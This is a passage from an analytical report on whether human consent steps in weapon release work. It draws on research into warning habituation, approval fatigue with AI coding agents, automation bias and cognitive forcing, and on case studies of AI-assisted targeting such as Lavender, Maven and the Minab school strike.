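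The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 contained a risky permission. For 55 students the warning always had the same design, and for 47 its appearance changed each time.

| Group | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same design every time | 87% | 55% |
| Varied design | 87% | 76% |
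| All students | 87% | 64% |

Each additional warning reduced the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7 per cent with the fixed design and 1.2 per cent with the varied design. After a day or more without warnings, the odds roughly doubled, though this estimate is imprecise.

More than a third of the warnings marked a real risk, so the decline can't be explained by real risks being rare. Unchanging content can't explain it either, because even in the fixed design the list of permissions changed from app to app, and only the layout stayed the same. The experiment suggests that new information is easy to miss in a familiar layout. The same could happen with a weapon-release prompt that names a different target each time but always in the same box.

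Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Refusing an app also meant having to find another. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw varied warnings faced no consequences either, yet kept refusing most risky apps. Their reply accounts well for the gap between the groups, but the fall from 87 to 76 per cent among students who saw varied warnings could have either cause. That rate was still falling when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off.

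Earlier laboratory studies tested more directly whether people notice a change. In a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and others, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people answered the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. In a 2007 experiment, people ignored fewer warnings in risky situations when the answer buttons moved to random positions, which kept them from pressing from memory.

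### Browser warnings, in 2013 and since

Laboratory studies before 2013 suggested that most people ignore browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt tested this on 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing between April and July 2013, counting how often people clicked through to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
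| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

"Alice in Warningland", a 2013 field study of browser security warnings, found that most people heeded five of the six warnings it examined, so repeated exposure to warnings in daily life had not made them useless. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while warnings about a website's identity were often caused by a careless site owner. People ignored the less reliable identity warnings more often, as we would expect if they were making considered decisions.

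The timing also suggests inattention. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's identity warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds. The most common reason for the warning was that the browser did not trust the issuer of the site's certificate. People clicked through 82 per cent of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were rarer, and people clicked through 57 per cent of them and took longer. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

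Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about harmful software and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Firefox's warning about a site's identity took three clicks, and about 85 per cent of the people who reached the last one went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then make however many clicks it takes. If so, adding a second "confirm" button to a weapon would probably do little to make people reconsider.

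Click-through rates also depend on whether a browser repeats a warning that the user has already accepted. Firefox could store a user's choice to accept a faulty site, but Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. A person who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a rate of 50 per cent in Firefox, if it stored the choice, and 90 per cent in Chrome.

These figures are out of date. Chrome's designers later used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice in the identity warning, and the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. They note that better design had raised compliance, but that earlier work suggested many people still didn't understand the warnings. People who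 don't understand a prompt can read all of it and still make the wrong choice.

Browser makers have also tried to interrupt people less. Google (2025) tested a warning that appears before Chrome opens a site without a secure connection. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. The test did not measure whether people heeded the warning.

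### Alerts in hospitals and prompts from AI agents

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors override many of these warnings, but an override is not necessarily an error. The doctor may have dismissed the warning unread, or may have read it and known that the patient had taken the interacting drugs safely for years. Telling these cases apart requires reviewing each patient's record, so an override rate alone is weak evidence of habituation.

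Browser and hospital warnings have one advantage over a weapon's consent prompt because they appear only when software suspects a problem, while the prompt appears before every release. AI coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a person's computer, often ask for approval in much the same way as the weapon's prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an approval rate of 93 per cent for permission requests in Claude Code, one such agent. Anthropic, its maker, put the rate at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

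Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate might be correct. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Early in a session about 17 per cent refused, but after 50 or more requests about 5 per cent did.

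This is close to the test proposed at the start, and testers did catch a smaller share of dangerous commands as requests repeated. But Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no project of their own to lose. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the fall may be because careless testers made up more of the later group. Even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command, which repetition within the session cannot explain. Some may have learned to click through such requests in their ordinary work.

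### A pilot and a targeting officer

The students in the app store experiment saw about 71 warnings each over three weeks. A targeting officer who approves 300 nominations a week would pass that number on the second day. A pilot who releases weapons ten times in a six-month deployment would need about three and a half years of deployments to reach it. The pilot's attention can also recover in the days or weeks between releases, while the officer returns to the same screen every morning. Habituation is therefore a much greater danger for the officer, especially where software keeps supplying targets, as a later section describes.

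Pilots can still become habituated to the consent step. Crews rehearse weapon release many times in training, usually on targets that the instructor means them to hit, so they may learn to treat consent as a step they always complete. Habituation can also spread from one signal to others that resemble it. In a 2012 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues review, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. A consent prompt that looks like every other box on a cockpit display may be easy to overlook, even the first time a pilot sees it in combat.

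Expertise probably offers little protection. Akhawe and Felt found that people who used test versions of browsers or the Linux operating system, presumably the more technical users, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other users. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. An officer can likewise be careful and well informed, and still approve a routine request without reading it closely.

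Officers may also overestimate their own care. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the results from Anthropic's testers, though the two groups were different people doing different work.

It is less clear how much higher stakes would change this, since none of these experiments put a life at risk. Clicking through a browser warning rarely hurts anyone, whereas an officer who approves a bad target may kill people and face an investigation. Higher stakes should make people much less likely to choose to skip the prompt, but may do less to prevent habituation, which people don't choose. Targeting officers may also get poorer feedback because, like drone crews, they may never learn who was hit.

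Varying the appearance of a prompt may be harder on a weapon than on a phone. Moving a consent button to a random place would make the operator look for it, but it would also slow an urgent shot and could cause the slips that the button is meant to prevent. Colours and flashing symbols already have fixed meanings on military displays, so designers have less freedom to vary them. Nobody appears to have published a test of varied prompts with weapon crews.

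Habituation also changes how much delay a prompt adds for each error it catches. In the earlier example, the step takes eight seconds and one proposed attack in fifty is wrong. If operators catch 17 per cent of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did early on, the delay per error caught is 8 / (0.02 × 0.17), or about 39 minutes. At 5 per cent, it is 2 hours and 13 minutes. In practice, operators who stop reading also answer faster. If they take two seconds and still catch 5 per cent, the delay per error caught falls to about 33 minutes. A commander who measured only the delay would conclude that the crew had become more efficient, although they now miss 95 per cent of the wrong attacks.

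## Does a forced pause or a forced first judgement lead to better decisions?

When people stop reading a consent prompt, designers can try a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think before they see or accept a machine's advice. It can make them wait, or make them commit to their own answer first.

Suppose software nominates a truck as an enemy vehicle. With a forced pause, the targeting officer must wait thirty seconds before approving the nomination, or before seeing it. With a forced first judgement, the officer looks at the picture and records "enemy", "civilian" or "unsure" before the software's answer appears.

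An officer can spend a forced pause thinking about something else. Recording a first judgement requires the officer to at least look at the possible target, and it exposes any disagreement with the software. But an officer who has recorded a judgement may be slower to give it up when the software is right.

### Why the order matters

Machine advice can sway even specialists' judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,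 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

Psychologists call this pull anchoring. People start from the first answer they meet, and because moving away from it takes effort, they stop too soon. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe it with a formula. Applied to the truck, it gives the odds that an officer will judge it hostile:

odds = (picture)^α × (software)^β × (prior)^γ

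The prior is the odds before the officer looks. The other two terms measure how strongly the picture and the software's answer favour "hostile" over "civilian". For a rational officer, the exponents are 1, and anchoring means β is greater than 1.

For example, suppose the prior odds are even, the picture favours a civilian truck by five to one, and the software's answer favours a hostile one by three to one. The odds that the truck is hostile are 1/5 × 3, or 0.6, so a rational officer holds fire. If β is 2, the officer treats the software's answer as nine to one, the odds rise to 1.8, and the officer attacks.

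Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction and varied how long they had to decide. With more time, people moved further from the prediction when it was wrong. This is the best support here for a delay on its own, because the advice was visible from the start, as it would be on most targeting screens. But the participants were working on the task throughout, and an operator waiting for a button to unlock while other target nominations queue up may not use the time the same way.

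In a second experiment, the team gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the other ways of dividing the time, though people disagreed with the AI more often when it was both unsure and wrong. A weapon that set its pauses this way would allow the least time to check a truck that the software had confidently misidentified.

### A wait and a first answer in one experiment

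Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both designs online with American adults and analysed the answers of 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

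In the simple designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared right away. The team compared these with three forcing designs. The first spent 30 seconds showing a message that the AI was processing the image. The second made people answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button. Some participants also answered questions with no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

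| Questions | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the simple designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs. People with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference.

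The last row shows why. If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, the overall score is 0.75 times the score when it is right plus 0.25 times the score when it is wrong. For the forcing designs, the score when the AI is right is therefore (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67 per cent, about five points below the simple designs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that forcing made people rely less on correct advice as well as on incorrect advice.

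Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong and how much worse a wrong attack is than a missed valid one. Suppose one nomination in fifty is wrong and targeting officers respond as these participants did. Out of 1,000 nominations, forcing would prevent about three wrong approvals (16 per cent of 20) and lose about 49 correct ones (5 per cent of 980). It would be worthwhile if a wrong attack were more than about 15 times as bad as a missed valid one. Many commanders would accept missing 15 trucks to prevent one wrong attack, but perhaps not 15 launchers about to fire on their own troops. The five-point loss comes from rounded averages, so the ratio is only a rough illustration.

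If the 30-second wait alone produced the 16-point fall, preventing one wrong approval would take 30 / (0.02 × 0.16) seconds of delay, or a little over two and a half hours. But the experiment cannot show whether the wait worked as well as requiring a first answer, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another and the main results combine them.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent. In the lower half, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves identify the right ingredient to replace, but only the upper half became significantly better at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right.

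Participants in the upper half, who gained most from the forcing designs, trusted them less than the simple designs and were less willing to use them often. The lower half showed no such difference. Across the whole group, people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An armed force that chose between two consent screens by asking crews which they preferred could therefore pick the worse one.

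### Deciding against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, added a countdown, which the nutrition task lacked, to a set of logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some had a random mixture of these three conditions.

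The larger experiment had 316 participants, some of whom worked under time pressure for twenty minutes. Under pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster and followed wrong advice more often than those in the other arrangements. This pattern did not appear without pressure. The order of advice therefore seems to matter most when time is short, which is also when a commander would be most tempted to skip the first judgement.

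An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept behaving in much the same way after the timer was removed. If crews do the same, a pause late in a hurried shift may not restore the care they would have taken at the start.

Requiring a first judgement doesn't necessarily add much time. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and others in which people took about as long whether they saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. But the same work raised the concern that experts who have already put effort into an answer may pay less attention to the advice.

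### Newer tests of judging first

Two experiments from 2026 compare advice given at the outset with advice given after a first judgement, and they point in somewhat different directions.

The more favourable result comes from a study of trainee teachers in China. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 of them to make their own judgement before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. For each classroom problem, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error.

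When the advice was wrong, people who judged first gave fully correct answers 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for people who saw the advice first. Those who judged first copied the wrong advice completely in 25.8 per cent of cases, compared with 46.8 per cent for the other group. When the advice was right, the two groups scored almost the same, at 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, but the interval around that comparison is wide enough that judging first could have moderately lowered scores.

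The group that saw the advice first also received a prompt to reread the problem and keep or change their answer. This resembles an ordinary confirmation step, but they still copied nearly half of the wrong recommendations. Yan did not test the advice-first order without the prompt, so the prompt may have helped a little. The study has one author and no public preregistration, and its trainees came from a single university. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a fielded system.

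The other experiment used a task closer to identifying a target. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from software that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one of their three experiments, 86 people worked without advice, with advice shown alongside the faces, or with a forced first judgement, after which the software's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs.

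Both kinds of advice beat no advice, but judging first did not significantly improve overall accuracy over seeing the advice at once. When the software was wrong, judging first led to more errors, because people who had independently made the same mistake saw no contradiction and did not look again. This happened in about a quarter of the cases where the software was wrong, or 1.92 per cent of all decisions. People accepted visible wrong advice in another 0.9 per cent, for a total of 2.82 per cent, compared with 2.12 per cent when the advice was visible from the start.

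When the software wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 84 per cent of the time. They were more confident when rejecting wrong advice than when accepting right advice. On a targeting screen, a forced first judgement would be useful when the officer sees a farm truck and the software reports an enemy vehicle. It would not help when poor light leads both the officer and the software to identify a gun that isn't there. The same weakness limits a second reader of the same X-ray.

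In the same paper, Kokje and colleagues let 80 participants ask for advice when they wanted it. Participants asked in about a quarter of the cases and tended to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not change.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), which used a task with more serious content, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. Judging first probably helps most when people can work out the answer from the available information without help. An officer may be able to do so with a clear picture of a truck, but not with a few grey pixels.

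### West Point cadets and nine countries

Research on soldiers is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults. The survey covered the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, along with urban adults in China and Russia.

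Both groups decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten scored rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. Participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers described each adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and described some as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

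In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In only those rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a poorly tested one, while the matched public barely distinguished between the two. Neither group responded very differently to advice from algorithms and advice from humans.

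Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the rounds counted seem to include those in which the person already agreed with the algorithm. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, so 702 people should have produced about 1,560 easier rounds with an algorithm, and the reported total is 1,592. Many of the apparent rejections may be cases in which people kept a correct answer that the algorithm had just confirmed.

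The cadets' better results may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot establish this because the public survey took place three years earlier, in 2022, and only the cadets earned course credit for taking part. The cadets' results also may not apply to officers with a queue of nominations. In the full nine-country sample, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to overtrust it, so one short course might not be enough.

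Neither study tested whether a forced pause or a forced first judgement improves decisions. All participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, so there was no group that saw the advice first to compare them with. The low rates of automation bias may be partly due to judging first, so they are not good evidence that bias would be low for a commander whose screen shows the software's answer first. The time limit varied, but it changed together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

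Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. As in the hospital simulations, frequent errors may have kept the participants more alert than a real targeting officer would be.

### Two strikes after hours of watching

In these experiments the false belief came from the machine and the person had seconds or minutes to correct it, whereas in two American strikes people formed the false belief themselves and had hours.

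On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had been following the vehicles for more than three hours and believed the passengers were Taliban fighters preparing to attack American special forces in the area. The military's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also criticised command posts for failing to give the ground commander analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

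Several observations could have changed the crew's minds. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported possible children, but a crew member doubted that children would be out at that hour. When the vehicles turned away from the American troops, the crew took this as an attempt to outflank the troops. The extra time gave the crew more evidence, but they interpreted each piece to fit what they already believed.

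The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 followed a similar course. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces had intelligence about a possible second attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber and the water containers he loaded for explosives. He worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

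Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

The formula that Rastogi and colleagues use for anchoring can also describe confirmation bias, in which the prior gets too much weight (γ greater than 1). Suppose a crew begin with odds of four to one that a car is hostile, and hours of video favour an innocent explanation by eight to one. A rational crew would end with odds of one to two and hold fire. If γ is 2, the prior odds are squared to sixteen to one, and the crew end at two to one in favour of attacking. They may also notice only the evidence that fits their initial belief, and then another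 hour of watching makes them more certain.

A longer pause would have added little in either case. A forced first judgement might not have helped either, since the crew's early judgement was the error. Said recommended a red team, a separate group whose job is to challenge the main team's conclusion, which would provide a second opinion from people who have not spent the day building the case. But both strikes came to public attention because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often long observation has led a crew to call off an attack.

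### Why a waiting period for guns is different

Supporters of enforced delay can point to laws that make people wait some days between buying a gun and collecting it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared American states over several decades and estimated that such laws cut gun homicides by about 17 per cent. Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found 2 to 5 per cent fewer gun suicides but no clear change in homicides. Both studies compare states that also differ in other ways, and their disagreement over homicides is a reason to be cautious about the 17 per cent estimate.

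Waiting periods probably work because impulses fade. Someone who wants a gun during a crisis or a quarrel may no longer want to use it several days later, even if they have learned nothing new. The waits also last days, whereas a pause before weapon release would usually last seconds.

Delay could help prevent an attack ordered in anger, for instance just after a unit has lost soldiers, because the anger may pass. But a crew who have misidentified a truck hold a false belief, which can survive a wait unchanged. Delay helps in that case only if somebody uses the time to get information the crew do not already have.

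## What changes when one approval covers many machine-nominated targets?

The operators described so far have mostly decided about one truck at a time. A machine-nominated target is one that software proposes for a person to approve or reject. Some systems can propose thousands a day, which gives commanders a reason to approve many with a single decision. The more targets one decision covers, the less time the approver may have for each, and the more likely it is that the facts about some of them will have changed before the weapon arrives.

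### One attack, a list or a class of targets

Batch approval lets one decision cover many targets, whereas per-engagement approval requires a person to make a decision for each attack. A commander might sign a list of fifty named buildings, which crews then attack over two days, or approve a class of targets, such as any rocket launcher in a particular valley before dawn, and leave a crew or a weapon to find them. Type 3 control in close air support is a small-scale version of this.

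| One decision covers | What the approver can know | What the approver cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, just before release | What the target looks like now and who is visible nearby | Anything the sensors miss or there is no time to look up |
| A list of named targets | What each site is for and whom an attack might harm, if someone has researched it | What has changed since the research, and who will be there at the time |
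| A class of targets in an area and period | The description, the limits, and how well the crew or software has applied them before | Which targets they will attack, how many, and who will be nearby |

These forms can be combined. A commander may approve a list of targets, and each pilot may still need clearance at the target, so the early approval adds a check. It replaces the later check only if nobody looks again, which can easily happen with long-range missiles, because a ship's crew launching a cruise missile cannot see the distant building it will hit.

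Someone who approves a long list should expect some of the targets to be wrong. If one target in fifty is wrong, a list of fifty has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong target (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a list of 1,000 will contain about twenty. A commander who approves the list is in effect deciding whether that error rate is acceptable. Fifty separate approvals would let through just as many wrong targets if the approvers caught none of them, but each approver would have been shown a particular target and had a chance to refuse it.

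### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known dispute about such approvals concerns two systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to the American news site Common Dreams, Gospel nominates buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. According to Democracy Now!, he reported that its list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that another program tracked them so that the military could attack them at home.

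Abraham wrote that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the Lavender software's lists, without requiring them to check why it had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male, in an extract published by Longreads (2024). Fortune (2024) contrasts this with earlier practice, when the military allowed an assassination only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

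If Abraham's account is right, officers still approved each person separately, but one general decision to trust the list had replaced the review that would have made each approval meaningful.

The Israeli military rejects this account. According to a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's data is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. This is a response to the charge that software chose whom to kill, but not to the charge that people approved its choices too quickly, since an officer who approves a name after looking at it for 20 seconds has still made a decision.

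Kahn and colleagues dispute the 20-second claim. In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, they call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 Washington Post article. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence in the intelligence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They do not set out the evidence, because they consider the controversy beyond the scope of their paper.

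Abraham's account rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. The 20-second figure comes from one of them, who was describing his own habit, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical review took. The rebuttal is also weak, at least as Kahn and colleagues present it. Records of when each name appeared on screen and when an officer approved it would settle the question, but the military does not seem to have published any.

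The two explanations are compatible. If commanders accept weaker evidence, the list grows and each reviewer has less time per name. The added names are also probably less reliable than the earlier ones. The Inquirer's column repeats +972's claim that Lavender was wrong 10 per cent of the time, sometimes flagging people who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone number. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 errors. If, for illustration, the strongest 10,000 cases were 95 per cent correct, about 12 per cent of the other 27,000 would have to be wrong.

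Checking that a target is male would not expose a man who has the same name as a militant. Suppose one name in ten were wrongly marked and the check exposed one in ten of those errors. At 20 seconds per name, the delay per error caught would be 20 / (0.1 × 0.1) seconds, or about 33 minutes, and more than 3,300 wrongly marked people would remain on the list. When errors are common, the delay per error caught can be low even if the check misses almost all of them.

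A longer review would have been possible with enough staff. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent twenty minutes on each of 37,000 names in about a month. But the military may not have had fifty suitable analysts to spare, and twenty minutes with the same intelligence might not have revealed that a phone had changed hands.

### Maven and the time for each target

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines military data and helps staff manage targets from detection to attack. It has become central to American operations, including the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how it moves possible targets into a queue for commanders to consider. Staff previously moved them by hand among eight or nine systems.

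In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before its makers added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. With these models, including Anthropic's Claude, it could process 5,000.

These are targets processed, not strikes approved, because staff may reject a nomination, merge it with another or save it for later. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, used a different measure. He said his command could "prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, which in military usage normally means attacking them. If both figures described the same day, about one processed target in five would lead to an attack, but no public figures show how many nominations staff rejected or why.

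The number of nominations still limits how long people can spend reviewing each one. One reviewer working nonstop for 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each of 5,000 targets.

| Reviewers on duty at every moment | Time for each of 1,000 targets a day | Time for each of 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

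Keeping 20 reviewers on duty takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. With only 20 people, each target gets less than two minutes. If two reviewers must examine every target independently, each has half that time. For comparison, the second nurse in the Sydney hospital study spent an average of 6.4 minutes checking one dose of medicine, and that check had no measurable benefit.

Reviewers can spend more time on some nominations than on others. If a lone reviewer spent five seconds on each of 4,000 of the 5,000 nominations, the other 1,000 could have a little over a minute each. But the reviewer needs some way to choose those 1,000. If the nominations the software is most confident about get the least time, a school that it confidently labels a barracks will get one of the shortest reviews.

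Twenty reviewers is a plausible number. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their time moving information around, so replacing them does not reduce scrutiny a hundredfold. But some of them could have noticed something wrong in the evidence they handled.

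Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. She argues that the speed is eroding the ability to check. His experience fits the research on repeated prompts, but it is one soldier's account and does not show that the targets he accepted were wrong. GZERO Media also does not place him in the Iran war.

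American officials reply that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by the CNN reporter Lyngaas. A Pentagon official told CNN that operators and their commanders, not the software, must answer for whether its use is lawful. Like the Israeli denial, these statements identify who is responsible, but not how long a person looked or what they looked at.

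According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

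### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. More than 1,000 other Iranian targets were attacked in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials who took part and spoke to Bloomberg News. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's report, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials describe small failures that accumulated, beginning with the intelligence.

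The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, the wall between the school and the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 and recorded them in a separate system that did not feed the database.

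According to a New York Times report summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture taken around 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. The staff's images may have been older or poorer than reported, or people may not have recognised what they showed.

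The site then entered Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials said staff had cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at U.S. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

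On this account, the software labelled a school as a barracks because it passed on a false record, not because it misread a picture. Some of the people using it assumed that it had checked the record. The controller and bomber crew in the Gaza Valley made a similar error when each relied on the other for facts that neither had verified.

A check by people trained to look for civilians was also missing. These reviews were routine, though not mandatory, before Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about two. The officials also blamed a decision to leave the team out of planning, so extra staff alone might not have helped. They could not say whether a review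 would have raised doubts about the site.

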